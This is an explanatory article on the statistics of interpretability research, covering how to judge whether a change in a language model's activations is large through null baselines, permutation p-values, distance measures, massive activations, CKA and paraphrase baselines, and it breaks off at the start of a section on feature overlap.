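# How to judge whether a change in a language model's activations is large

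## What an activation shift is and what it has to be compared with

An activation is the list of numbers that a language model computes at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word). An activation shift, or displacement, is the difference between two activations recorded under different conditions. The conditions may be two prompts, two versions of the model, or one model with and without an intervention. Almost any edit to a text shifts the activations, so the size of a shift means little until someone compares it with the shifts that occur when the supposed cause is absent. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, needs this comparison because it often relies on activation shifts. For example, a team might interpret a shift caused by a prompt or by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of texts) as a sign of deception, refusal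 or a new persona.

*Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (Ghosh, Datta and colleagues, 2026) compares the activations of BERT-base on two sentences, "Enjoying a beautiful day at the park!" and "Enjoying a beautiful walk at the beach!" BERT-base is an older language model with 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation. The paper subtracts one sentence's layer-8 activation from the other's at each of the ten tokens, then adds up the lengths of the ten differences to get 73.6. It concludes that changing two content words "dramatically altered" the representation of the sentence.

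They did not compare the 73.6 with anything. Their token-by-token figures are a reason for some caution, because the edited words moved by 17.8 ("day" to "walk") and 15.8 ("park" to "beach"), while the eight unedited tokens contributed 39.9, more than half of the total. Such a sum also tends to grow with the number of tokens, so a gentler edit to a longer sentence could score higher. In other sentences, Ghosh and colleagues found that the activation of a typical word has a length of about 20, which gives a sense of scale but doesn't show whether 17.8 is unusual when one noun replaces another. To judge that, one would need to compute the same sum for other edits, such as replacing "beautiful" with "lovely" or putting two different nouns in the same places. If a hundred unremarkable edits gave sums between 60 and 90, 73.6 would be ordinary, whereas sums between 5 and 15 would give "dramatically"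 some support.

### Where activations come from and how researchers measure a shift

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each token position is the embedding plus the output of every layer so far, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

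Attention heads, which are components within the layers, copy information from one token's residual stream to another's. This is why "at" shifted by 8.9 in the BERT example although the word stayed the same. In models that generate text, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Many studies therefore record activations at the last token of the prompt, which can contain information from all the tokens before it.

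A single coordinate of the residual stream has no fixed meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers commonly use two methods to get something easier to interpret.

One is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a small number of active features. Ideally, each feature responds to a pattern that a person can recognise. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses public SAEs for Google's Gemma-3-27B model, one for each layer. Each has 16,384 features, of which roughly 10 to 20 are active at a time. The features that are non-zero for a given text, layer and token position form the active feature set. In these terms, a shift means that some features have left the set and others have joined it. A common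 measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two sets of 15 with 10 features in common have an overlap of 10/20, or 0.5. To judge whether losing a third of the active features is a large change, one has to know how many drop out when "begin" replaces "start".

The other is the difference-in-means direction. Researchers collect activations **h** from many prompts in each of two conditions, average each group, and subtract:

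**d** = (mean of **h** in condition A − mean of **h** in condition B), scaled to length one

Projecting an activation onto **d** gives a single number for how far it lies towards condition A. Researchers can also add the direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering:

**h** ← **h** + α**d**

where α sets the strength.

The measurement depends on which conditions are compared. Ghosh and colleagues compared different prompts on the same model. Each data point in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model at one prompt and one token position. In steering, researchers compare the same model on the same prompt with and without an added vector. They choose the size of the shift at the layer where they add the vector, so any finding has to come from what happens after that layer.

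The comparison between models also gives a reason to doubt that a single cut-off for "large" would work for all of them, since the same amount of movement can have different consequences in different models. The study examined how well an autoencoder that describes activations in words could still reconstruct them after fine-tuning. For a Llama model, reconstruction got worse as the shift grew (a correlation of −0.74). The correlation was weak for two Gemma models and practically absent for a Qwen model (0.05).

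### Three separate questions

When someone claims that a prompt "activated the model's deception direction", they are usually making several claims at once. It helps to pull them apart:

- Does the shift exceed ordinary variation, such as the variation that comes from rewording the prompt?
- Does the shift belong to the named concept, or to something that came along with it, such as topic, length or answer format?
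- Does the shift change what the model does?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others, and researchers have now measured examples of most of the ways the answers can differ.

The size of an activation shift can be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, whether the shift is large or small. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2-2B-it, a small model that always wraps its JSON output in code fences (the marks that set code apart from text). They took a direction from the model's output weights and added it to the activations at layers 20 to 25. The added vector was only 0.6% as long as the activation, so a search for large shifts would probably have missed it, but it removed the fences on every query. None of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect on the fences.

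*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse case in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers shifted neurons they had linked to a particular language, then shifted randomly chosen neurons by the same amount, measured in each neuron's own standard deviations. Damage to the target language was 1.395 for the language-linked neurons and 0.013, or about 1% as much, for the random ones. The random shifts also damaged other languages exactly as much as the target, as one would expect of noise.

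A direction can track a concept well but have little influence on behaviour. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, the finding that people take different risks after a loss they have settled than after one that is still open. From 756 matched pairs of prompts, they built a difference-in-means direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. It separated settled from open outcomes on new prompts, including a set written by a different model. They steered along this direction at five strengths while the model chose a wager and a risk level, and the median change in both choices was zero at every strength.

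Walsh and Barkett's data also contain a misleading correlation. Across all prompts, wagers were about 84 Swiss francs larger for each standard deviation increase in the reading on the direction. Once they controlled for features of the prompts such as subject and amount, the figure fell to about 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Steering with a closely related direction did have an effect when the model labelled scenarios instead of betting on them, raising the share labelled as settled from 14.0% to 19.8%. The null result therefore covers only risk-taking, in one small model and at one layer.

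Galeone and colleagues found a sharper split with questions about invented entities, such as the capital of a country that does not exist. A difference-in-means direction separated these from questions about real entities without error. Adding that direction made the model refuse less often and fabricate more.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) helps explain such results for SAE features. It distinguishes input features, which capture patterns in the text the model receives, from output features, which directly influence the tokens it generates. Amplifying a feature with a high input score and a low output score has no meaningful effect on the generated text. A newly active feature may therefore reflect only what the prompt is about.

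A direction can also have a larger effect than random directions without representing the intended concept. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered four models on NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built their directions from multiple-choice questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Steering raised the score of the target answer relative to the alternative by 4.63 more than random directions of the same length did. From that result alone, a researcher might well have reported a direction for social norms.

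They then kept the direction fixed and reassigned the letters. If the direction represented "expected", its effect should have moved to whichever letter now stood for "expected". Under the five new assignments, the effect on the original letters stayed between 3.00 and 4.13, while the effect on the original meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. The direction mostly controlled the answer letter. Length was again a poor guide to effect. A component with 15.4% of the direction's squared length retained 96.3% of the letter effect, and the remaining 84.6% retained 1.0%. However, in a fuller test that also varied the order of the options, the Qwen model followed meaning more than letter, and on a second dataset of moral judgements the steering followed meaning overall. It seems that researchers have to test case by case whether a direction represents its concept.

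*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successful steering identifies a way to influence the model's behaviour. The stronger claim that the model represents the concept needs further evidence, such as the direction still working on other kinds of text.

Researchers also need to define "what the model does" before the experiment starts. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and edited a single neuron. On one prompt, the answer changed from 17 to 15. On another, the edit changed the probabilities of the candidate numbers, but the answer remained 17. The second result is an effect on behaviour if behaviour is defined by the probabilities, but not if it is defined by the answer.

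### Comparing a shift with a null baseline

Judging whether a shift exceeds ordinary variation starts with a null baseline, which is the distribution of shifts measured when the claimed cause is absent. For example, if the claim is that a sentence announcing a safety test shifts a model's activations, a reasonable null baseline would be the shifts measured when that sentence is replaced with others of the same length that don't mention a test.

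Researchers can then describe the observed shift in several ways. Its percentile is the share of null shifts that fall below it. Its effect size is the distance between it and a typical null shift, expressed as a ratio or in standard deviations. Its p-value is the probability of a shift at least this large if the claimed cause makes no difference. With B null values, the formula is:

p = (1 + number of null values at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

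If none of 99 null shifts is as large as the observed shift, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four are, p = 5/100 = 0.05. For the BERT sentences, 99 ordinary two-word edits would have been enough to compute a p-value for the 73.6.

The 1s added to the count and to B are easy to leave out, but Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why they are needed. If the claimed cause does nothing, the observed shift is one more draw from the same distribution as the null values, so with 99 null values it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the largest. Dividing the count by B would instead give p = 0 when no null value is as large as the observed shift, which no finite number of comparisons can justify. The error matters most when B is small. By their formula, a researcher who uses 20 null values, divides by 20 and accepts anything at or below 0.05 will report an effect about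 9.5% of the time when there is none, nearly twice the intended rate. The calculation also assumes that the null values are independent draws, so 99 variations on a single prompt can support little beyond a claim about that prompt.

Running many tests creates another problem, known as multiple comparisons. Someone who tests all 16,384 features of an SAE at p ≤ 0.01 should expect about 164 to pass by chance. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For an overall error rate of 0.05, each feature then needs p ≤ 0.000003, which requires at least 327,679 null values. Phipson and Smyth give a genetics example in which 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 random shuffles each. The uncorrected formula yields about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene differs between the groups. No later correction can remove these, because zero multiplied by any number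 of tests is still zero. Searching through layers also involves multiple comparisons, so a team that reports the layer with the largest shift should also take the largest shift across layers in each null comparison.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a failure of this kind. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. The paper recommends the same p-value formula for interpretability research and stresses that comparing against each null baseline tests a different hypothesis. In one of its tests, every layer of BERT predicted sentiment far better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from copies of the network with random weights.

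Even with a suitable null baseline, a small p-value does not show that a shift is large. Suppose that 99 null shifts all lie between 1.00 and 1.04, with a median of 1.02, and the observed shift is 1.05. The p-value is 0.01, although the shift is only 3% larger than a typical null shift. Collecting 999 null values in the same range would lower p to 0.001 without changing the shift. With only 9 null values, a researcher cannot get below p = 0.1, even if the observed shift is ten times larger than all of them. Standard deviations can also mislead, because a 3% difference may amount to three or more of them when the null values barely vary. It therefore helps to report the ratio of the observed shift to a typical null shift as well.

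## How the choice of distance changes the answer

The ratio of an observed shift to a typical null shift depends on how one measures distance. An edit that moves an activation three times as far as a typical rewording does by straight-line distance can move it about nine times as far by cosine distance. The two measures even rank some pairs of shifts in opposite orders. A threshold for "large" therefore applies only to the distance measure used to set it.

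### Seven measures of a single shift

Let **h** be the activation in the first condition, **h′** the activation in the second, and **Δ** the difference **h′** − **h**. The length (or norm) of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, and the length of **Δ** is written ‖**Δ**‖.

| Measure | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | ‖**Δ**‖ | How long the activations are, and how much they ordinarily vary |
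| Relative distance | ‖**Δ**‖ / ‖**h**‖ | How much the activations ordinarily vary in each direction |
| Cosine distance | 1 − **h**·**h′** / (‖**h**‖ ‖**h′**‖) | Any change in length |
| Mahalanobis distance | √(**Δ**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**Δ**) | The raw size of the shift |
| Standardised projection | **d**·**Δ** / s | Everything at right angles to **d** |
| Jaccard overlap | shared features / features in either set | How strongly each feature is active |
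| KL divergence | Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) | Anything that leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged |

In the Mahalanobis distance, **Σ** is the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction and which coordinates vary together. The distance measures the shift in standard deviations of ordinary variation. Researchers have to estimate **Σ** from samples, and with 4,096 numbers per activation, they need more than 4,096 samples to invert it. With fewer, they have to blend in a simpler matrix, and the distance then depends on which matrix they choose and how much weight they give it.

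In the standardised projection, **d** is a direction of length one, such as a difference-in-means direction, and s is the standard deviation of the readings on **d** among prompts in the same condition. In the KL divergence, p and q are the model's probabilities for each possible next token y before and after the shift. Jaccard overlap depends only on which features are active, so a feature that falls from 0.01 to 0 lowers it, but one that rises from 5 to 50 doesn't change it.

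A large coordinate that is the same in two activations makes them look closer by relative and cosine distance, but doesn't affect the Euclidean distance. For example, (100, 3, 4) and (100, 4, 3) differ by (0, 1, −1), which has a length of 1.41. Each activation is about 100 long, so the relative distance is 1.4%, and the cosine distance is 0.0001. Without the first coordinate, the Euclidean distance is still 1.41, but the relative distance is 28%, about 20 times larger, and the cosine distance is 0.04, about 400 times larger.

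Suppose a second edit changes (100, 3, 4) to (102, 3, 4). Its Euclidean distance is 2, which makes it the larger edit by that measure. By cosine distance, the first edit is about 200 times larger, because the second barely changes the vector's direction. If the first coordinate ordinarily varies with a standard deviation of 10 and the other two with 0.5, independently of each other, the Mahalanobis distances are 2.8 for the first edit and 0.2 for the second. The Mahalanobis comparison seems the most sensible of the three, but it requires knowing those standard deviations.

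When two activations are equally long, their cosine distance is half the square of their relative distance. In the example, half of 0.28² is 0.04. Because of the squaring, a ratio of 3 between relative distances becomes a ratio of 9 between cosine distances. Cosine similarity, which is one minus cosine distance, can therefore make large shifts look small. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typos affect activations, reports angles in degrees for this reason. A rotation of 30° moves an activation about three times as far as one of 10°, but the cosine similarities are 0.866 and 0.985. In the three models studied, a single typo rotated the activation at the mistyped token by 43° to 56° on average. This is a cosine similarity of 0.73 to 0.56 or, if the length is unchanged, a relative distance of about 73% to 94%.

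Cosine similarity is useful when only direction matters, because it ignores length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses it to check whether the differences between individual pairs of activations point the same way as the steering vector built from them. In other studies, length is informative. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) uses the movement of activations across tokens and layers to predict whether a model's answer is correct. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity made the predictions worse in Qwen3 models, at times worse than chance. In two models without the same reasoning training, the cosine version was sometimes as good or better.

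### Massive activations, off-centre activations and depth

Real models have values like the 100 in the example. These massive activations are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured their influence in the middle layers of ten models. The first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The Euclidean distance between activations at two token positions in such a layer may therefore reflect little more than whether one of them has a massive activation.

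Averaging over a text doesn't remove the problem. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, while a comparison of word pairs was being debugged, averaging the activations over all tokens gave cosine similarities of about 1.000 for practically any pair, including random ones, because one early token dominated every average. The researchers then left out the first position, which is a common remedy, but Delisle and Tan found that it doesn't always work. It reduced the dominant component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. The share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B it was 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last one.

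Sparse autoencoders inherit the distortion, both in how researchers evaluate them and in which features they learn. The usual score is the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs. If w is the dominant component's share of the variance, the unexplained part splits as follows:

unexplained overall = w × (unexplained along the component) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the dominant component almost perfectly, so that component adds almost nothing to the reported error. If the component holds a share w of the total variance, the error on everything else is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. In GPT-2, w is 0.97, which makes the factor about 33. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant component unexplained.

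An SAE can rebuild the dominant component from one feature that points along it, or from dozens of partly aligned features whose other parts cancel out. The common TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, does not favor the first solution. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B had some alignment with the dominant component. Jaccard overlap between active feature sets at such a token would mostly reflect how the SAE happened to divide up one large direction.

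These features also take up most of the top places in importance rankings. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. A researcher who inspected the top-ranked features would have seen mostly features specific to one training run.

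Their remedy is to remove the dominant component before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, leaving the aligned features (0.7–3.9% of those in use) out of the ranking gives a similar benefit. The two Gemma 2 models they tested, where the dominant component accounted for 70% and 78% of the variance, hardly needed the correction. Normalising the activations or excluding the extreme ones also reduced the distortion in several public SAEs.

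Even without a single giant coordinate, activations can be off-centre, with a large component common to all of them. Any two then point in roughly the same direction, so cosine distance barely separates them. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) tested this with nineteen text encoders. For encoders whose vectors pointed in similar directions, measures based on ranks or absolute differences beat cosine by about 0.05 in rank correlation. Removing the top few directions nearly erased that advantage but made little difference for encoders whose vectors were already well spread.

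Subtracting the mean activation is a gentler correction, and it would have removed the 100 in the three-coordinate example. The result then depends on which texts are used to compute the mean. Removing top directions is also risky, because the concept under study might lie partly along one of them. It is safest to report the distance both before and after the correction.

Raw distances are also hard to compare across layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that the average length of a residual-stream activation increases from layer to layer, so a Euclidean distance of 5 might be a big change near the start of a model and a small one near the end. A plot of raw Euclidean shifts across layers will tend to rise even if the relative shift is constant, so a peak in the late layers is weak evidence that a concept "emerges" there.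 To compare neighbouring layers, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues subtracted each layer's mean and then used cosine similarity.

### Measuring a shift by its effect on the output

KL divergence avoids these problems of scale because it compares probabilities instead of activations. It can also be related to the size of the shift. For a small step of size c along a direction **v** of length one,

KL ≈ ½ c² **v**ᵀ**Fv**

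where **F** is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to a step in each direction. There is no term in c alone because KL is zero when c is zero and can never be negative. The bottom of a smooth curve is flat, so the first thing to appear is the curvature. Doubling a small step therefore roughly quadruples its KL.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives **F** for layers in the middle of a model. The remaining layers turn a small step **Δ** into a change **JΔ** in the final activation, where **J** is a matrix of derivatives. The output weights turn that change into changes in the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. This gives **F** = **J**ᵀ**HJ**, where **H** is the covariance of the tokens' output weights under the current probabilities. In plainer terms, the KL is about half the variance of the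 logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability (*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, 2026). If every logit rises by the same amount, this variance is zero and no probability changes.

Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and a step raises one logit by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. The variance of the logit changes is 0.01, so the approximation gives a KL of 0.005, which matches the exact value to three decimal places. With changes of 2 instead of 0.1, the approximation gives 2.0, but the exact value is 1.33. The approximation can also be too low. If a token has a probability of 0.01 and the step raises its logit by 5, the approximation gives 0.12, but the exact KL is 0.86. This kind of error is a particular concern in safety work, which often studies behaviour that the model rarely shows. For large steps, one has to run the model and compute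 the KL directly.

Two steps of equal length can have very different effects. If **v**ᵀ**Fv** is 0.5 for one direction and 0.0005 for another, the second step has to be about 32 times longer to produce the same KL. Wang and colleagues found that sensitivity in GPT-2 Small fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred of its 768 directions. The effective number of directions that mattered was 2% to 17% of the total, depending on the layer. This may explain how Galeone and colleagues could remove Gemma's code fences with such a short vector, since they took the vector from the model's output weights.

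Wang and colleagues also tested the correction in practice by steering models towards different verb forms, such as "runs" instead of "run", and measuring how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens changed. When they replaced **F** with Euclidean geometry, this unwanted change, in KL divergence, was 1.3 times as large in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times in Qwen3-8B (medians). In the two larger models, the advantage of using **F** was no longer significant in the deepest layers tested. All three concepts were verb endings, so the gain for a concept such as refusal is unknown.

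For the same reason, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compare steering directions at equal KL on unrelated prompts rather than at equal length. **F** varies from prompt to prompt, so directions matched on one set of prompts may not be matched on another. A next-token KL of zero also doesn't prove that a shift is harmless, because attention can carry the altered activation to later tokens, and the effect may appear only several words later.

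### Changes of direction and changes of length

Researchers sometimes assume that an activation's direction carries its meaning and that its length hardly matters, which would favour cosine distance. Vardhan and Teja (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, using Pythia-410M activations with lengths of 15 to 25. They either rotated each activation in a random direction or rescaled it without rotating it, moving it the same Euclidean distance in both cases, and compared the damage.

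At a distance of 1, rotation raised the model's prediction error by 0.368 and rescaling raised it by 0.009, a ratio of 42.9 before rounding. The ratio fell to 5.4 at a distance of 5 and 1.4 at a distance of 20. On subject–verb agreement, however, rescaling did more harm. At a distance of 5, it cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation cut it only to 87.9%. The cosine distance between the rescaled activations and the originals is exactly zero.

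In TinyLlama-1.1B, unlike Pythia, rescaling increased prediction error about five times as much as rotation did at small distances. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation layer is responsible. OPT-1.3B uses the same type as Pythia and showed the same pattern in prediction error, but these models differ in many other ways too. So there seems to be no general rule about whether direction or length matters more.

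Two changes matched in distance at one layer can differ in distance at later layers. Rotation and rescaling were each set to a distance of 5 and applied at eight consecutive layers. By the final layer, the distance had grown to 123.8 for rotation and 38.9 for rescaling.

### Comparing whole populations of activations

The comparisons so far assume that the activations' coordinates correspond. This fails for two models trained separately, because coordinate 17 in one is unrelated to coordinate 17 in the other. Researchers instead run both models on the same inputs and ask whether the two sets of activations have the same shape. Let **A** and **B** be the two models' activations, with one row per coordinate and one column per input, after subtracting each row's mean.

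Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how strongly the coordinates of the two models vary together across the inputs:

CKA = ‖**AB**ᵀ‖² / (‖**AA**ᵀ‖ ‖**BB**ᵀ‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the clouds are identical up to rotation and overall scale, and one minus CKA serves as a distance. The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible:

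minimum over rotations **R** of ‖**B** − **RA**‖²

Both methods subtract the mean from each set of activations, so they would show no difference if a system prompt moved every activation by the same vector. A difference-in-means direction would capture that whole change.

Early work on these measures showed that they could give conflicting answers to basic questions. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether measures respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to other changes. Their threshold was the distance between BERT models that differed only in random seed. They then deleted the principal components of the last layer, starting with the smallest, and recorded when each measure first exceeded that threshold.

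CKA crossed its threshold only after 97% of the components had been deleted. By then, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier trained on the activations had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes crossed its threshold at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%. A measure based on canonical correlations, which measures how well patterns match regardless of how much variance they hold, crossed its threshold at about 55%. But it failed the opposite test, because it placed layer 7 of one network further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. CKA is insensitive because the largest components dominate the sum, which also distorts SAE scores.

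*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended the testing to 24 measures and six tests, such as whether a measure can distinguish networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on random ones. No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for models of graphs. Scores also depended on how the data was prepared. On the random-label test with BERT, two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first scale the data to a standard size scored 0.49 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect. CKA's first place is an average over tests, and its results varied between them. On one BERT task, its correlation with differences in the models' outputs was 0.48, but its correlation with differences in their accuracy was −0.06.

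CKA also needs its own null baseline, because it doesn't fall to zero for unrelated data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level rises with the number of coordinates d relative to the number of inputs n. For pure random noise it is about d/(n + d), so two unrelated sets of noise with 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 inputs would score about 0.8. Real activations vary in fewer directions than noise does, which lowers the chance level, but a CKA of 0.8 still can't count as high similarity by itself.

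One solution is to shuffle how inputs in one model are paired with inputs in the other, recompute the similarity score many times, and count only the amount by which the original score exceeds the shuffled ones. Researchers used this correction to test the claim that language and vision models grow more alike as they become more capable. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based only on whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both models, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The two measures' agreement before the correction was therefore partly an artefact.

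*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, October 2026) suggests that researchers may worry too much about which named measure to use and too little about the options within each one. The study compared 27 representations of speech with the acoustic layout of vowels in fifteen languages, using CKA, Procrustes and representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA tabulates the distances between all pairs of items in each system and correlates the two tables. The three measures ranked the representations almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Part of that agreement came from easy cases such as untrained networks. Among the sixteen trained models and standard audio features, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.91.

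However, analysts have to choose which distance to use in RSA's tables and how many dimensions to keep in Procrustes. Khaous and Wisniewski asked whether RSA and CKA responded differently to the number of vowels in the comparison. In four of five configurations, switching between cosine and Euclidean distance reversed the answer. The choice of vowels had an even larger effect. If two analysts each picked five English vowels at random and measured the difference between the same two representations, their results would be 0.146 apart on average, when the difference they were trying to measure was 0.0545.

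These figures come from speech, apart from one check with images that concerned only the choice of layer, and they don't predict how much a result about text or deception would change. The general point still applies, because RSA leaves the choice of distance to the researcher whatever the data are. Choosing which prompts to compare is also similar to choosing which vowels to compare. Speech results are easier to check, because acoustics provides an independent account of how the sounds should be arranged. Nobody has an equivalent account for a model's activations on honest and deceptive answers.

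### What to do when the measures disagree

The choice of distance often doesn't change the answer. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports almost identical results for cosine, Euclidean and rank-based distances. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that cosine distance supported a layout of emotions first obtained from how well classifiers could separate them. Repeating an analysis with a different distance takes little work and, if the results agree, rules out the choice of distance as the explanation for them.

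When measures do disagree, the pattern can show what kind of shift it is:

- A large relative distance with a small cosine distance points to a change in length.
- A cosine distance that becomes large only after subtracting the mean points to a shared component that was hiding the shift.
- A large Mahalanobis distance with a small Euclidean one means that the activation moved in a direction where it normally hardly varies.
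- A large distance by any of these measures with almost no KL means that the shift has little effect on the next token, at least on that prompt.

The best measure depends on the claim being made. KL suits claims about the next token, while the standardised projection suits claims about a named direction. Mahalanobis distance is a good default for claims that something unusual happened inside the model, if there are enough samples to estimate it. Whichever measure is used, the null shifts need to be measured at the same layer and token positions as the observed shift, with the same corrections.

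Researchers have to choose the distance measure before they see the results. Trying seven measures and reporting the one with the smallest p-value is another case of multiple comparisons. If the measures were independent, a 5% threshold would give at least one false positive about 30% of the time. In practice the measures are correlated, so the true rate is between 5% and 30%, but it is hard to say where in that range.

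When distance measures give different results, the null shifts can settle whether the observed shift is large if they go through the same selection as the observed shift, as Gröger and colleagues recommend for the choice of layer. Suppose an observed shift is larger than all 99 null shifts by cosine distance but unremarkable by the other six measures. The cosine result alone gives p = 0.01. But someone free to pick the measure would have found any shift just as exceptional if it ranked first on at least one of the seven. If a different shift ranks first on each measure, that includes 7 of the 100 shifts (the observed shift and the 99 null shifts), and the p-value is 0.07.

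The choice of distance can also hide a shift. A team that wants to show that fine-tuning left a model essentially unchanged could report a raw cosine similarity of 0.9999. In a layer with massive activations, that number might be accurate but provide almost no evidence that the model is unchanged.

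## Studies that reword a prompt without changing its meaning

One way to obtain null shifts is to reword a prompt without changing its meaning. Suppose someone attributes a shift in a model's activations to the prompt's announcement of a safety test. Researchers can reword the prompt, keeping the announcement, and measure how far the activations move when only the phrasing changes. The distribution of those shifts is the paraphrase baseline.

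*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a baseline can overturn a conclusion. The study measured answers, but the same reasoning applies to activations. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender in 919 cases from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference, about 137 cases against 130, was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase baseline, the 14.9% would look like gender bias.

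They explain that nobody can change the gender alone, because swapping words also changes the sentence's vocabulary and sometimes its grammar. Similarly, a sentence that announces a safety test has its own vocabulary and tone. The baseline estimates how much of the shift that vocabulary and tone could account for.

### How to build a paraphrase baseline

The paraphrases should change about as much text as the edit under study. Yang and colleagues computed the share of tokens that each targeted edit changed, then asked a language model for a paraphrase that changed the same share, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts failed, they used the closest one below the target. The paraphrases therefore almost never changed more text than the targeted edits, so too much change in the paraphrases can't explain a failure to detect a real effect.

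They then compared the two edits prompt by prompt:

difference = distance(original, targeted edit) − distance(original, paraphrase)

A paired test checks whether the average difference is above zero. The pairing helps because some prompts are sensitive to any edit. Yang and colleagues used distances between answer probabilities, but the formula also works with distances between activations. They applied the test to an earlier benchmark study that had reported that medical models react to a patient's gender and to writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, while chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold.

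With one paraphrase per prompt, researchers can test the average shift over many prompts, but they can't tell whether the shift on a particular prompt is unusual. Judging a single prompt takes several rewordings of it, and at least 19 to reach p = 0.05 under the p-value formula for null baselines.

The token position at which activations are read also affects how much they differ. If "The committee voted to approve the budget on Tuesday" and "On Tuesday, the committee approved the budget by vote" are compared at the last word, the result includes the ordinary difference between "Tuesday" and "vote". Reading both activations at the full stop avoids this. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, ended all their prompts with the same suffix at the same token positions, so any difference between activations in the suffix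 has to come from the earlier text. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, kept one phrase unchanged in every version of a prompt and read the activation at its last token, wherever the phrase appeared.

Finally, the shift between two unrelated sentences of similar length in the same language gives the scale an upper reference point.

### How many features survive a rewording

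*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, by Sripad Karne, applies most of these steps to active feature sets. Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, with about a third each from news, educational texts and travel guides. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic script, and text converts between them letter by letter, so Karne could change the script and nothing else.

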